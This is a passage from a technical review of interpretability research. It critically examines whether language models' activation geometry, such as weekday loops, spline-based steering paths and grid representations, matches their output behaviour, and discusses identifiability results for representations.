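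The prompt could also change the kind of shape. When it arranged the seven days in a family tree instead of a cycle, the activations in both large models grouped the days by generation. But the activations matched the tree structure only loosely. In trees made from arbitrary nouns, parents and children were the pairs farthest apart, although they are the only pairs a tree links directly. The activations would have failed a test that required linked items to be neighbours, and David and Fomin do not claim that they reproduce the whole tree.

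They claim that the fit to a declared order rises with model size within each family, but their figures only partly support this. The largest model in each family scored best, but Qwen-9B scored worse than Qwen-4B on days, and the scores of the three smaller Gemma models on months fell slightly as size increased.

Gemma-31B always named the next day in the declared order correctly. But when the models had to answer at once, accuracy over one to six steps was only 57 per cent for Gemma-31B and 44 per cent for Qwen-27B. When they worked through the steps in writing, they scored 100 and 99 per cent. Under the ordinary calendar, both stayed near perfect at every number of steps without written working. Gemma-31B's activations fitted the declared loop about as well as they fitted the calendar loop, but its immediate answers were much worse in the declared order. A correlation with the expected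 loop therefore does not show whether the model can use the loop to count several steps ahead.

To test whether the model uses the representation it has formed, the researchers replaced one day's activation with another's at the token for the day's name. Suppose the prompt asks what follows Monday and the swapped-in activation comes from Friday. With the ordinary calendar, Gemma-31B answered "Saturday". With a scrambled order, it gave whichever day followed Friday in that order. It did this for all 42 pairs of days in both scrambled orders they tried, while swapping in random numbers of the same size produced the required answer only at chance rate. Gemma-12B and Qwen-27B showed the same pattern. In the smallest Gemma model, the swap worked 90 per cent of the time with a scrambled order and never with the ordinary calendar.

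This shows that the model reads the day from the activation and then applies the order in the prompt. David and Fomin conclude that it computes the answer instead of looking it up in a stored table. A fixed table in the weights would indeed give the same answer in both contexts, but the model could also find Friday in the list written in the prompt and copy the next entry, which requires no loop or distances. They also made the swap at the day's own token, where the geometry they measured still followed the calendar. The declared loop appeared only towards the end of the prompt. They acknowledge that their swaps do not identify which direction in the activations carries the effect. The experiment is therefore good evidence that geometry can follow a new context, but weak evidence that the model uses that geometry to answer.

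### A record of failed predictions

Readers can judge a theory's predictions better if they also see the ones that failed. Shi and colleagues use a lattice of criteria to compare models with one another, rather than geometry with behaviour. They fixed their predictions and decision rules before running many of their experiments and published the outcomes in an appendix. The list has 31 rows, some of which contain several predictions. The predictions held in full in at least ten rows and failed wholly or in part in at least eleven. Most of the other rows contain predictions that were undecided or never tested, or rules for classifying a result with no definite forecast.

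Part of their work shows how an accommodated result can lead to a real prediction. Along the BLOOMZ family of language models, the correlation between size and CKA fell from 0.89 to −0.02 when they corrected for chance. They worked out an explanation afterwards. CKA gives randomly paired items a higher score when activations vary along more directions, so the correction can lower the scores of larger models more. They then examined new LLaMA-1 models one at a time and, before comparing any of them with a vision model, predicted that the correction would lower the correlation by at least 0.10. It fell by far more, in the reversal described earlier. Three model sizes are too few for statistical significance, but they had not used this result to build the explanation.

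The same prediction, the explanation's main one, failed in the Pythia family, where seven sizes allowed a proper significance test. The correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. Shi and colleagues note that the uncorrected score rose faster than the chance level in this family, and their explanation allows the correlation to survive in that case. This reading is fair and has some independent support. They had also used the explanation to forecast which of two models would score higher after the correction. The method gave a forecast in 352 of 357 comparisons, and all of those forecasts were right.

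Predictions were least successful when they were applied to a new setting. The researchers had proved that, in a simplified mathematical model, two training objectives produce representations with the same ranking of distances but different distances. All nine of their main predictions about that model held, which they describe as a check on the theorem and the analysis code. They then trained image networks that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. In all 64 pairs of networks, even the nearest neighbours differed, and the prediction failed by the rule set beforehand.

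A prediction fixed in advance can still carry little risk of failing. Under one rule, the links shared by two models' spanning trees counted as mostly a matter of nearest neighbours if, among other conditions, at least 70 per cent of them joined an item to its nearest neighbour. But such links make up about 85 per cent of each tree, so a random selection would have met that condition. Two other predictions went undecided because the rival forecasts were too close together to distinguish, which the plan had allowed for. The main test of the theory of neighbour overlap never took place, because none of the methods for making the forecasts passed a preliminary check.

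Shi and colleagues report these problems themselves, along with seven errors in the design of their network experiments. They have published the plans except for ten files, which they are withholding for now. For some predictions, the evidence that they came before the result is a file's creation time, so outsiders have to take part of the record on trust.

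## Testing the match by intervening on activations

A model's internal distances can match its output distances even if its later layers don't use them. Researchers can test whether the later layers use them by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted one curve through the activations and another through the outputs. They compared distances along the two curves, and also moved the activations along the first to see whether the outputs moved along the second.

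The analysis below of whether each result could have come out differently is original to this report, so Wurgaft and colleagues have not had a chance to answer it.

### Two curves through averaged points

Most of the work used Llama 3.1 8B and four sets of questions: 49 about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about letters of the alphabet and 909 about people's ages. Starting from the activations at layer 28 and the outputs, the researchers built the two curves as follows:

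1. Reduce each activation from 4,096 numbers to 64 by keeping the directions in which the activations vary most, a method known as principal component analysis.
2. Average the activations for each answer. There are 7 of these averages, or centroids, for weekdays and 91 for ages.
3. Draw a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the centroids. The curve closes into a loop for weekdays and months, and stays open for letters and ages.
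4. Average the outputs in the same way, take the square root of every probability, and draw another spline through the results.

Taking the square roots of the output probabilities, as the Hellinger distance does, places every output on a sphere, because the squares of those roots add up to one. The researchers kept the behaviour curve on that sphere so that every point on the curve corresponds to a valid set of probabilities. Both splines pass through all their centroids, so neither can fit them badly.

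The table sets the study's correlations with distance along the behaviour curve beside the source of each activation curve's order.

| Task | Order of the centroids on the activation curve | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line activation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | Angle around the loop of activations | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | Angle around the loop of activations | 0.89 | 0.53 |
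| Letters | Alphabetical | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | Numerical | 0.999 | 0.36 |

### Distances along an imposed order

For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order themselves, so the activation curve for ages runs from 10 to 100 however the activations are arranged. For weekdays and months, they took the order from the activations rather than the calendar. They do not state in their appendix which order the behaviour curve follows. If both curves follow the same order, a high correlation is easy to get.

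Suppose five activations A to E are all exactly 1 apart, so that they have no order at all. The outputs of a fully confident model are also all 1 apart. Now join A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E with straight segments in both spaces. Along these paths, A is 1 from B, 2 from C, 3 from D and 4 from E. All ten distances are the same in both spaces, so the correlation is exactly 1. Any other order would give the same result, provided that both paths used it. If one path instead ran A, C, E, B, D, the correlation would fall to −0.1. The score shows that someone joined the points in the same order twice, and nothing about whether the points had an order to begin with. (A spline bends between its points, so the lengths change a little, but they still grow with the number of steps.)

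With 91 ages, only large-scale differences in spacing can noticeably lower the correlation. If all steps were equal on one curve and every other step on the second curve were twice as long as its neighbours, the correlation would still exceed 0.9999. If instead all the steps above age 55 on the second curve were twice as long as those below, it would fall to about 0.96. The reported 0.999 therefore rules out a broad imbalance of this kind, but it gives almost no information about local spacing. The lower figure for months shows that the method does not always give a near-perfect score.

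Wurgaft and colleagues noticed part of the problem. For most tasks, they added points along the curves between centroids, and they left out pairs of points on the same stretch of curve because these "would inflate the correlation by construction". But on an open curve every distance is a sum of the same few gaps, so leaving out some pairs cannot make the rest independent. The added points also come from the splines, not the model.

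The low straight-line correlations are weaker evidence for the curves than they appear, even for ages, where the evidence looks strongest. They compare straight-line distances in the activations with distances along a curve in the outputs. Distance along a curve grows with every step, while straight-line distance can level off. If straight-line distances between ages rose steadily up to a gap of five years and then stayed constant, their correlation with the number of years would be about 0.38, close to the reported 0.36, even though the ages were in perfect order. Hellinger distances also level off, so a fairer comparison, which the paper does not give, would use straight-line distances for both activations and outputs.

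A null comparison with shuffled orders would show how much of the score comes from the method itself. The researcher would put the centroids in a random order, fit both splines in that order, compute the correlation, and repeat this many times. Seven days allow only 360 possible loops, so the researcher could try them all. If most of them also scored around 0.99, calendar order would not explain the result. In a harder test, the researcher would find the shortest loop through the activations and, separately, the shortest loop through the outputs, then check whether both visit the days in the same order. Weekdays would probably pass, since the activations and outputs are both already known to follow the calendar.

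### Steering through ordered stops

To steer from Monday to Thursday, Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 points on a path between the two centroids. For each point, they ran the model on 16 ordinary questions, replaced the last token's activation with that point, and averaged the resulting outputs. Along the spline, the most probable answer moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, but along a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. In some tasks, unrelated words received more probability near the middle of the line than any single answer did.

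To measure how unnatural an output *p* is, they found the nearest point *q* on the behaviour curve and calculated

$$D(p,q)=-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}=-\log\big(1-d_H(p,q)^2\big)$$

They called the sum over all 50 points the energy of the path. A path whose outputs never leave the behaviour curve has zero energy. The last two columns below show the average energy per point, converted into a Hellinger distance.

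| Task | Energy, spline | Energy, straight line | Hellinger distance, spline | Hellinger distance, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

The spline's energy is about 2.8 times lower on average, and the difference is statistically significant in every task. Goodfire's own summary, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, calls such results striking because the two geometries "need not align at all".

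Much of the advantage, though, follows from how the researchers built the paths. The spline from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, which are averages of activations that normally lead to those answers, while the straight line does not. Putting one of these averages into a late layer will usually produce something like the normal output, and the behaviour curve passes exactly through the normal output. In one example, the spline runs from age 36 to age 91, passing through the centroids for the 54 ages in between. The researchers used only 50 points on this path, so almost every point is close to an average of natural activations.

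Steering through the stops in order does not guarantee natural outputs. The outputs between stops could have been anything, and the energy for ages is well above zero. Of the 42 weekday journeys, 14 connect neighbouring days and so have no stops in between. If the spline also beat the straight line on those 14, the stops could not be the reason. A path of straight segments from each centroid to the next would be another useful comparison. If it did as well as the spline, steering would need the stops but not the curve.

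The energy also does not measure order, because the nearest point can be anywhere on the behaviour curve. A path that visited Monday, Friday, Tuesday and Thursday could score well if its outputs between those days stayed close to the curve. The evidence for the claim about order comes from the plots of how probability shifts from answer to answer.

The two methods also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. Steering along the spline replaced only the 64 main components and kept the rest of the original question's activation, while straight-line steering replaced everything. It is hard to say which method this favours, but it means that any difference in energy could come from the shape of the path, from how much was replaced, or from both.

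Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, note that the spline method requires a researcher to supply labelled centroids and decide beforehand whether the curve should close. They trained a network to place activations so that the distances between them match the Hellinger distances between outputs, without labelling individual questions or choosing a shape. Steering with the learned distances reached the target answer in all four tasks. Compared with the spline method, its outputs stayed closer to the behaviour curve for weekdays (by a factor of 12) and months (by a factor of 2.4), but strayed further from it for letters and ages. The improvements are partly expected, because the method learned from the same kind of output distance that the energy measures. They are still evidence, at least for weekdays, against treating the spline through the activations as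 the best way to produce natural behaviour.

### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They took 20 points along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search began from a straight line between the two centroids and adjusted 32 of the 64 components, and the quantity it minimised was the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the targets. They then measured how close the resulting path was to the activation curve, using

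$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{sum of squared distances from the path to the activation curve}}{\text{sum of squared distances from the path to its own mean}}$$

| Task | R², optimised path | R², straight line | Share of the gap to 1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 | 60% |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 | 63% |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 | 71% |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 | 30% |

The hypothesis was more likely to fail this test than any of the other main tests. The search used no information about the activation curve between the endpoints, and it started on the path that would be wrong if the hypothesis were true. For weekdays, it adjusted 32 numbers to match only eight probabilities, so many different activations could have produced the required outputs, and the search could easily have found some far from the curve. It moved towards the curve in every task, although in the ages task it closed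 less than a third of the gap.

The score counts only the directions that account for 99 per cent of the variation in the spline path. The optimised path can differ in other directions without affecting the score, so even a perfect score would not show that the two paths coincide. For months, letters and ages, the search also included a small penalty that kept the size of the activation close to that of the endpoints. On a loop centred on the origin, a straight line between two points passes through smaller activations, so this penalty favours the arc. The search for weekdays had no such penalty, so the weekday score of 0.77 is free of this bias.

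Starting the search from several places would make the result more informative. If paths that began far from both the straight line and the spline also ended near the spline, the outputs would seem to require activations of that shape. If they ended elsewhere, the shape found would depend on where the search began.

### Grids learned from the prompt

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested structures invented for the experiment, using a task that Park and colleagues had introduced in 2025. They assigned ordinary nouns such as "film" and "rain" to positions on a 5 × 5 grid, and gave the model a list of 2,048 words produced by a random walk between neighbouring positions. A model that works out the layout can predict which words may come next. They also used a 9 × 9 cylinder, where the model put over 80 per cent of its probability on words that could come next.

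For both the grid and the cylinder, which existed only in the prompt, they fitted surfaces instead of curves and found correlations of 0.99 between distances along the two surfaces. Moving an activation along one axis of the activation surface shifted the output along that axis and left the other nearly unchanged, while steering in a straight line made the output jump between the endpoints.

The correlations are less impressive because the researchers gave each word its true position in the layout when they fitted the activation surface. They apparently did the same for the outputs, where it matters a lot. The model's output is its prediction of the next word. Two neighbouring positions on a grid have no neighbours in common, just as a white square on a chessboard borders only black ones. If a model predicted the walk perfectly, the outputs for neighbouring positions would therefore be 1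 apart in plain Hellinger distance, the maximum. Diagonally adjacent positions inside the grid share two of their four neighbours, so their outputs would be only 0.71 apart. A position's nearest outputs would then not be those of its neighbours on the grid. The grid seen in distances along the behaviour surface may therefore come largely from the coordinates the researchers supplied. A table of plain Hellinger distances between the 25 averaged outputs would show how far the actual model departs from this ideal case.

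The straight-line correlations are better evidence, although Wurgaft and colleagues present them as the weaker alternative. They were 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. The researchers added no extra points for the cylinder, so its correlation uses distances between actual centroids, with no order imposed on the activations. But if the behaviour surface mostly reflects the supplied coordinates, the activations have been matched to the layout described by the prompt rather than to the model's behaviour.

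### A car whose outputs come from its activations

The network trained on videos of a car in a valley outputs images, so the researchers needed another way to obtain probabilities for the car's position. They divided the track into sections, took a typical activation *μ*ᵦ for each section *b*, and defined the output for an activation *v* as

$$p_b=\frac{e^{-\lVert v-\mu_b\rVert/\tau}}{\sum_c e^{-\lVert v-\mu_c\rVert/\tau}}\qquad\text{with }\tau=0.5$$

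The probability of a section is high when the activation is close to the typical activation for that section, so these probabilities are another description of distances between activations. Deleting the part of the network that draws the frames would not change them. So neither the correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves nor the correlation of 0.06 for straight lines is independent evidence about behaviour.

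The reverse test has the same weakness. The optimised paths ended an average of 0.29 from the activation curve, compared with 2.22 for the straight line. But the formula turns 64 activation numbers into 128 probabilities, and the researchers chose 128 so that each target would have a locally unique solution. A search that matches the probabilities on the curve is therefore almost bound to return to the activations that produced them.

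Wurgaft and colleagues report that frames decoded along the curve show the car moving smoothly, while those decoded along the straight line are blurred. If the network's own decoder produced these frames, they count as the network's behaviour and could test whether its geometry matches that behaviour. Goodfire's interactive demonstration, *Mountain Car position steering*, doesn't provide this independent test because it blends the 20 recorded frames whose activations are nearest. A blurred picture there means only that the path has moved away from recorded activations.

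### The reply to the triviality problem

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can find almost any algorithm in a network if they use a sufficiently flexible map. They suggest describing a network by positions along curves and surfaces fitted to naturally occurring activations, and say that this constraint "helps rule out degenerate solutions".

A spline fitted to natural activations for the seven weekdays cannot work as a lookup table for arbitrary sentences, and steering along it keeps activations near those the model produces by itself. But this constraint limits where the curve can go, not the order of its points or whether it closes. One could draw an equally smooth curve through the centroids of an untrained network. Fitting to natural activations therefore also needs the usual null comparisons, and the paper reports none with shuffled orders or untrained networks.

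Deep Manifold's blog post *Single Token Geometry 04* objects that the study gives no mathematical reason why the distances should match. The objection is fair, since such a reason might predict the gaps between days as well as their order.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. Their method relied on knowing how the items in each domain relate, and they say one that didn't need this knowledge would apply much more widely. They studied only the next token, whereas a trait such as sycophancy shows up over whole passages. They also steered only final answers, not the intermediate results a model uses to compute them.

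### Steering a mean without changing the spread

Flaws in steering are easier to detect when the output has two measurable properties and the intervention should change only one. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its prediction for the next number is a distribution with a measurable mean and standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, this prediction closely matched the distribution the list was drawn from.

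The researchers held the standard deviation at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. The activations formed a smooth curve. The researchers then tried to raise the model's mean from 300 towards 700. When they moved the activations along a straight line, the model's standard deviation had grown far beyond 100 by the time the mean reached 500. It stayed much closer to 100 when they moved the activations along a spline through the centroids. The straight-line result shows that the model does not treat the points between two activations as intermediate estimates with the same spread.

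The spline's success is less informative, for the same reason as with weekdays. One of its centroids comes from lists with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, which is the target. Fitting the spline without the lists whose means were near 500 would test whether it can predict the target.

The same study suggests caution about calling broad outputs unnatural. When the numbers in a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the mean of the model's output distribution adjusted quickly, but the standard deviation first rose and took about 300 tokens to settle. The model therefore passed through broad distributions as its estimate changed, rather than moving along the curve of constant spread.

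Sarfati and colleagues made one prediction about activations they had not used for fitting. They fitted one curve for different means and another for different standard deviations, then added the two to predict the activations for other combinations, but the predicted positions did not match the real ones. The effects of the mean and the standard deviation on the activations apparently interact, so a researcher cannot work out the whole surface from two of its curves. This work used only lists of numbers, and the researchers say that continuous quantities such as the mean are harder to identify in ordinary language.

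### Steering vectors without the expected features

A steering method can change behaviour as intended without using the representation that researchers expect. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tests for this in straight-line steering with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label many of them with concepts. If a steering vector for a concept represents that concept, breaking the vector down into features should produce the feature labelled with that concept.

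Shukla tested 950 concepts using four ways of making steering vectors at five layers of Gemma 2 2B, an instruction-tuned model from Google. The expected feature was among the 20 strongest at most 0.4 per cent of the time. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors calculated directly from activations seemed to align with the dictionary, but mostly with features for formatting and syntax. Vectors found by training had the largest effects on behaviour but were almost at right angles to the expected features.

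This test is valuable because it compares the result with chance. A researcher who looked only at the overall alignment might have counted the formatting features as a success.

The dictionary may be part of the problem. A feature's label may be wrong, or the dictionary may divide one concept among many features, which is especially likely if the concept lies on a curve. A sparse autoencoder also learns from ordinary activations, while a steering vector is often a difference between activations, so its breakdown of the vector may be unreliable even if every label is right. Shukla's result refutes the combined claim that the vectors represent the concepts and that the dictionary can reveal this, but it does not show which part is false.

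The failure could also come from how the steering vectors were trained rather than from the dictionary. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that vectors altered at right angles to their original direction kept 95 to 100 per cent of their effect. If many different vectors steer equally well, nothing in training favours the one that matches a labelled feature. To separate the explanations, a researcher could build steering vectors out of features known to change the output, add ordinary variation between prompts, and check whether the procedure recovers the features.

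## When identical behaviour allows different geometry

Many different steering vectors can have the same effect on a model's output, and many arrangements of activations can produce exactly the same outputs. This complicates testing whether a network's internal geometry matches its behaviour, because the test relies on two assumptions that are only partly true: that behaviour constrains geometry, and that whatever matters for behaviour shows up clearly in the geometry.

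### Stretching activations without changing any output

A language model has a list of output weights for every token, each as long as the model's final activation. It multiplies the activation by a token's weights, position by position, and adds up the products to get a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If *f*(*x*) is the final activation for input *x* and *g*(*y*) is the list of weights for token *y*, then

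$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)^\top g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)^\top g(y')}}$$

Now take any invertible matrix *A*, which is a linear change that another matrix can undo. Multiply every activation by *A*, and every list of output weights by the inverse transpose of *A*. The new logits are

$$\big(Af(x)\big)^\top\big(A^{-\top}g(y)\big)=f(x)^\top A^\top A^{-\top}g(y)=f(x)^\top g(y)$$

The matrices cancel, so every probability stays the same for every possible input.

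Distances between activations change. Suppose three inputs have the activations (0,0), (1,0) and (0,2). The nearest neighbour of (0,0) is (1,0), at a distance of 1. If *A* stretches the first axis tenfold, (1,0) moves to (10,0), and the nearest neighbour is now (0,2). A token with output weights (3,1) gave (1,0) a logit of 3. Its weights become (0.3,1), which give (10,0) the same logit. With every token's weights adjusted this way, the network's outputs stay the same on every prompt.

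| Relation among final activations | After an invertible linear change |
|---|---|
| Two inputs have different activations | Survives |
| One activation is midway between two others | Survives |
| The step from *a* to *b* equals the step from *c* to *d* | Survives |
| A flat boundary separates two groups | Survives |
| Points on a circle follow each other in a certain order | Survives, though the circle may become an ellipse |
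| Two activations are nearest neighbours | Can change |
| One pair is closer together than another | Can change |
| Distances are proportional to output distances | Can change |

All four claims defined earlier, from shared neighbours to equal distances, are claims about distance, so a network's outputs alone never settle them.

At the final layer, relations that survive a reversible linear map automatically match the outputs. If one activation is midway between two others, its logits are midway between theirs, and its probabilities are proportional to the square root of the product of theirs. Testing these relations is therefore informative only at earlier layers, where later computation might not preserve them. Having few items also weakens the test, since a reversible linear map can rearrange the average activations for the seven days of the week almost arbitrarily. The order of the days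 around the loop is guaranteed to survive only if the averages lie exactly in a plane, and real averages never quite do.

Distances are still meaningful, because a trained network has one particular set of activations, and we can check whether the distances between them match the distances between its outputs. Since a network could produce the same outputs without a match, something about training must produce the match when it occurs. This makes a match more interesting than if the outputs guaranteed it.

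Distances also affect how easily noise can change an answer. In the example, adding 1 to the first coordinate changes the token's logit by 3 in the original network but by only 0.3 in the stretched one. Kornblith and colleagues argued that similarity measures should ignore rotations but not stretches, partly because the relative sizes of activations matter for the task. This is a good reason to care about distances, but the outputs don't determine them.

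### Rescaling hidden neurons

Earlier layers have a similar freedom. *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough* (Leblanc, Rasolomanana and Armenta, 2024) builds on a 2021 result by Armenta and Jodoin. They showed that one can multiply each hidden neuron's activation by its own non-zero number and adjust the rest of the network so that the network still computes the same function. This is easy to check with a ReLU neuron, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. If we multiply the weights and bias feeding into the neuron by ten, its activation becomes ten times as large. If we then divide the weights leading out of it by ten, the next layer receives the same input as before.

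For many other kinds of neuron, the nonlinear function has to change too, so the result may not be a network that anyone would build. The freedom is smaller than at the final layer because it stretches each neuron separately, without mixing them. It can still change nearest neighbours, since the stretch in the example acts on a single coordinate.

Leblanc and colleagues conclude that arguments from hidden activations are inconsistent unless they also hold for every rescaled version of the network. They propose studying a matrix, computed for each input, that is the same in all versions. Dinh and colleagues had already used such rescaling in 2017 to argue against the theory that networks generalise well when training ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error. But Leblanc and colleagues' conclusion is too strong for claims about a single trained network.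 If the weekday loop in Llama 3.1 8B matches the model's answers, that remains true even if a rescaled copy lacks the match. The copy is a counterexample only to the claim that any network with those answers must have that loop.

### What identical outputs do determine

At the final layer, an invertible linear change is the only freedom left, provided that the outputs are varied enough. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, restate this theorem from earlier work, including a 2021 paper by Roeder and colleagues. Suppose that two models have final activations *f* and *f*′ of the same length and give every token the same probability on every input. Pick a reference token *y*₀. Dividing the probability of *y* by that of *y*₀ removes the softmax denominator, so the models must agree that

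$$f(x)^\top\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)=f'(x)^\top\big(g'(y)-g'(y_0)\big)$$

Write this equation for as many tokens as there are numbers in the activation, and put the differences in output weights into the columns of two matrices, *L* and *L*′. Then

$$L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x)=L^{-\top}L'^\top f'(x)$$

The last step works only if *L* is invertible, which means that the tokens' weights must differ in every direction of the activation space. The activations must also vary in every direction. Nielsen and colleagues point out that GPT-2 easily has enough tokens for the first condition, because it has about 50,000 tokens and each activation contains far fewer numbers.

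A study that records only a few outputs loses most of this guarantee. The eight probabilities in the weekday study add up to one, so only seven are independent. Seven numbers cannot determine the 4,096 numbers in an activation, even up to a linear change. The theorem also covers only the final layer, and nobody has a comparable result for intermediate layers such as layer 28, which the weekday study used.

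### When outputs are nearly identical

Two separately trained models almost never have exactly the same outputs, so the practical question is whether similar outputs imply similar representations. The answer depends on how one measures similarity between outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$$

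Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily close to zero even when no linear map relates their final activations. They constructed two models whose output weights all have the same length. The second model uses the same weight directions but assigns them to different labels, and its activations are moved to match, so each input still gets the right label. As a result, the labels have different neighbours in the two models. As the weights get longer, both models become more confident and their outputs converge, but their activations don't change. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length rose from 3 to 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two representations are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

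The days of the week show why this can happen. Suppose a model assigns 90 per cent probability to the right day, 4 per cent to each of its calendar neighbours, and 0.5 per cent to each of the other four days. A second model swaps the probabilities of the two neighbours with those of two other days. The KL divergence between the models is 0.146. If both become more confident, assigning 99 per cent to the right day and a tenth of the previous probability to each wrong day, the divergence falls to 0.015. The relative probabilities of the wrong days still differ between the models as much as before, and these determine the order of the days in the outputs.

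Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar representations in trained networks. They trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final activations. In one classifier, trucks lay between cars and ships, while in another they lay between cars and horses. The two had almost the same test loss, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not close. This shows that models that perform about equally well can have different representations, which is weaker than the theorem. In simpler experiments, wider networks had more similar outputs and more similar representations.

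A follow-up paper uses a measure that does not ignore small probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, shift each input's logits so that they average zero, and then compare the two models' logits *u* and *u*′ directly:

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2$$

In the weekday example this distance is 4.16 at both levels of confidence. Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small logit distance does guarantee nearly linearly related final activations. A small KL divergence gives a guarantee too if no probability is below some minimum *τ*, because then

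$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

This bound is far too loose to use. With 50,000 tokens, *τ* can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the divergence is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.0001 would guarantee only that the squared logit distance is below about 2,300.

They tested the difference in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. On an artificial task with seven labels, teachers and students were all 99.9 per cent accurate. Students trained to minimise KL divergence had a mean canonical correlation with their teacher of 0.58, compared with 0.999 for students trained to match logits. In one illustrated case, a class had the same nearest neighbours in the teacher and the logit-trained student, but not in the KL-trained student. On images of birds, linear classifiers could predict attributes such as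 crest colour from the teacher, but hardly at all from the KL-trained students.

These experiments are less conclusive than they look, because on both the artificial task and the birds the logit-trained students also had the smaller KL divergence from the teacher. The KL-trained students may have been worse imitations. The theorem does not depend on these results, but it guarantees only linear relations, so even a student with exactly its teacher's logits could have different nearest neighbours.

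### Equal roles, unequal strength

The stretched network was a mathematical construction, but ordinary training produces something similar. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features of an input at once, each with its own output. In the simplest case, the input was 32 binary digits. An easy feature was the value of one digit, and a hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The two features were statistically independent, and the trained network computed both perfectly on new inputs.

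Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, then examined the layer just before the outputs. They predicted each neuron's activation from the value of one feature and calculated how much of the layer's total variance this explained. The easy feature explained over 50 per cent and the hard one only about 5 per cent.

Distances between activations in this network therefore can't be proportional to distances in its behaviour. Changing either the easy or the hard feature alone flips one output, but changing the easy feature moves the activations about 3.2 times as far, because it has ten times the variance and variance grows with the square of distance. Stretching the activations along the hard feature until the two distances were equal, and shrinking the output weights to compensate, would give a network with the same answers.

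Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The other cause seems to be that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. To check whether exactly one of two digits is 1, for example, it can look for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", or for "at least one" and "not both". These methods produce different intermediate results, so the researchers also measured the variance explained by all possible patterns of the relevant digits, which includes any such result. With this broader measure, and with the hard feature learned first, the gap disappeared and in some cases slightly reversed.

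Other incidental properties had similar effects. Networks represented a feature less strongly if it appeared in 10 per cent of the training data instead of 50. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, generally gave more variance to the features they reported earlier in a sequence. There were also exceptions. One type of vision network, the ResNet, represented shape more strongly than colour in pictures of single objects, although it learned colour first. Simple networks trained with a common optimiser, Adam, and moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) ended up slightly favouring hard features. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming it always has the same direction.

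The weakly represented feature still controlled the output. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference between activations with and without each feature, then added or subtracted that difference as the network ran. This reversed the network's answer about that feature without affecting its answer about the other, unless the change to the hard feature was extremely large. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change.

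### What the usual analyses miss

Methods that favour high variance can overlook such a feature. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two largest principal components of the activations, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly. Its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. With more easy features in the task, the hard one shifted to components with even lower variance. The weekday study used 64 components, many more than four, but the number needed depends on how many stronger features there are.

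Regression has the same problem. A model that predicts this network's activations from the easy feature alone would explain over half their variance but miss one of the two things the network computes.

Similarity analysis can rank whole networks misleadingly. Lampinen and colleagues compared a network that had learned both an easy and a hard feature with networks that had learned only one of them. The network with both features looked very similar to networks with only the easy feature and very different from networks with only the hard one. Even networks that had all learned the same hard feature didn't look particularly similar to each other. Neuroscientists often treat the similarity between individuals as a ceiling on how well any model could do. But if two brains compute the same thing in incompatible ways, a model could reach that ceiling without doing that computation.

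A different similarity measure is unlikely to fix this. Replacing ordinary distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of activations, gave similar results. Giving every direction equal weight would be no better, because only two directions in this network's last hidden layer can affect its two outputs and the rest would add noise. Interventions help, but researchers usually use the same variance-based methods to choose what to intervene on. Lampinen and colleagues recommend first describing the behaviour as completely as possible, then looking for the activity behind each part of it. That is feasible for a network with two outputs but much harder for a language model, because nobody has a complete list of what the model computes.

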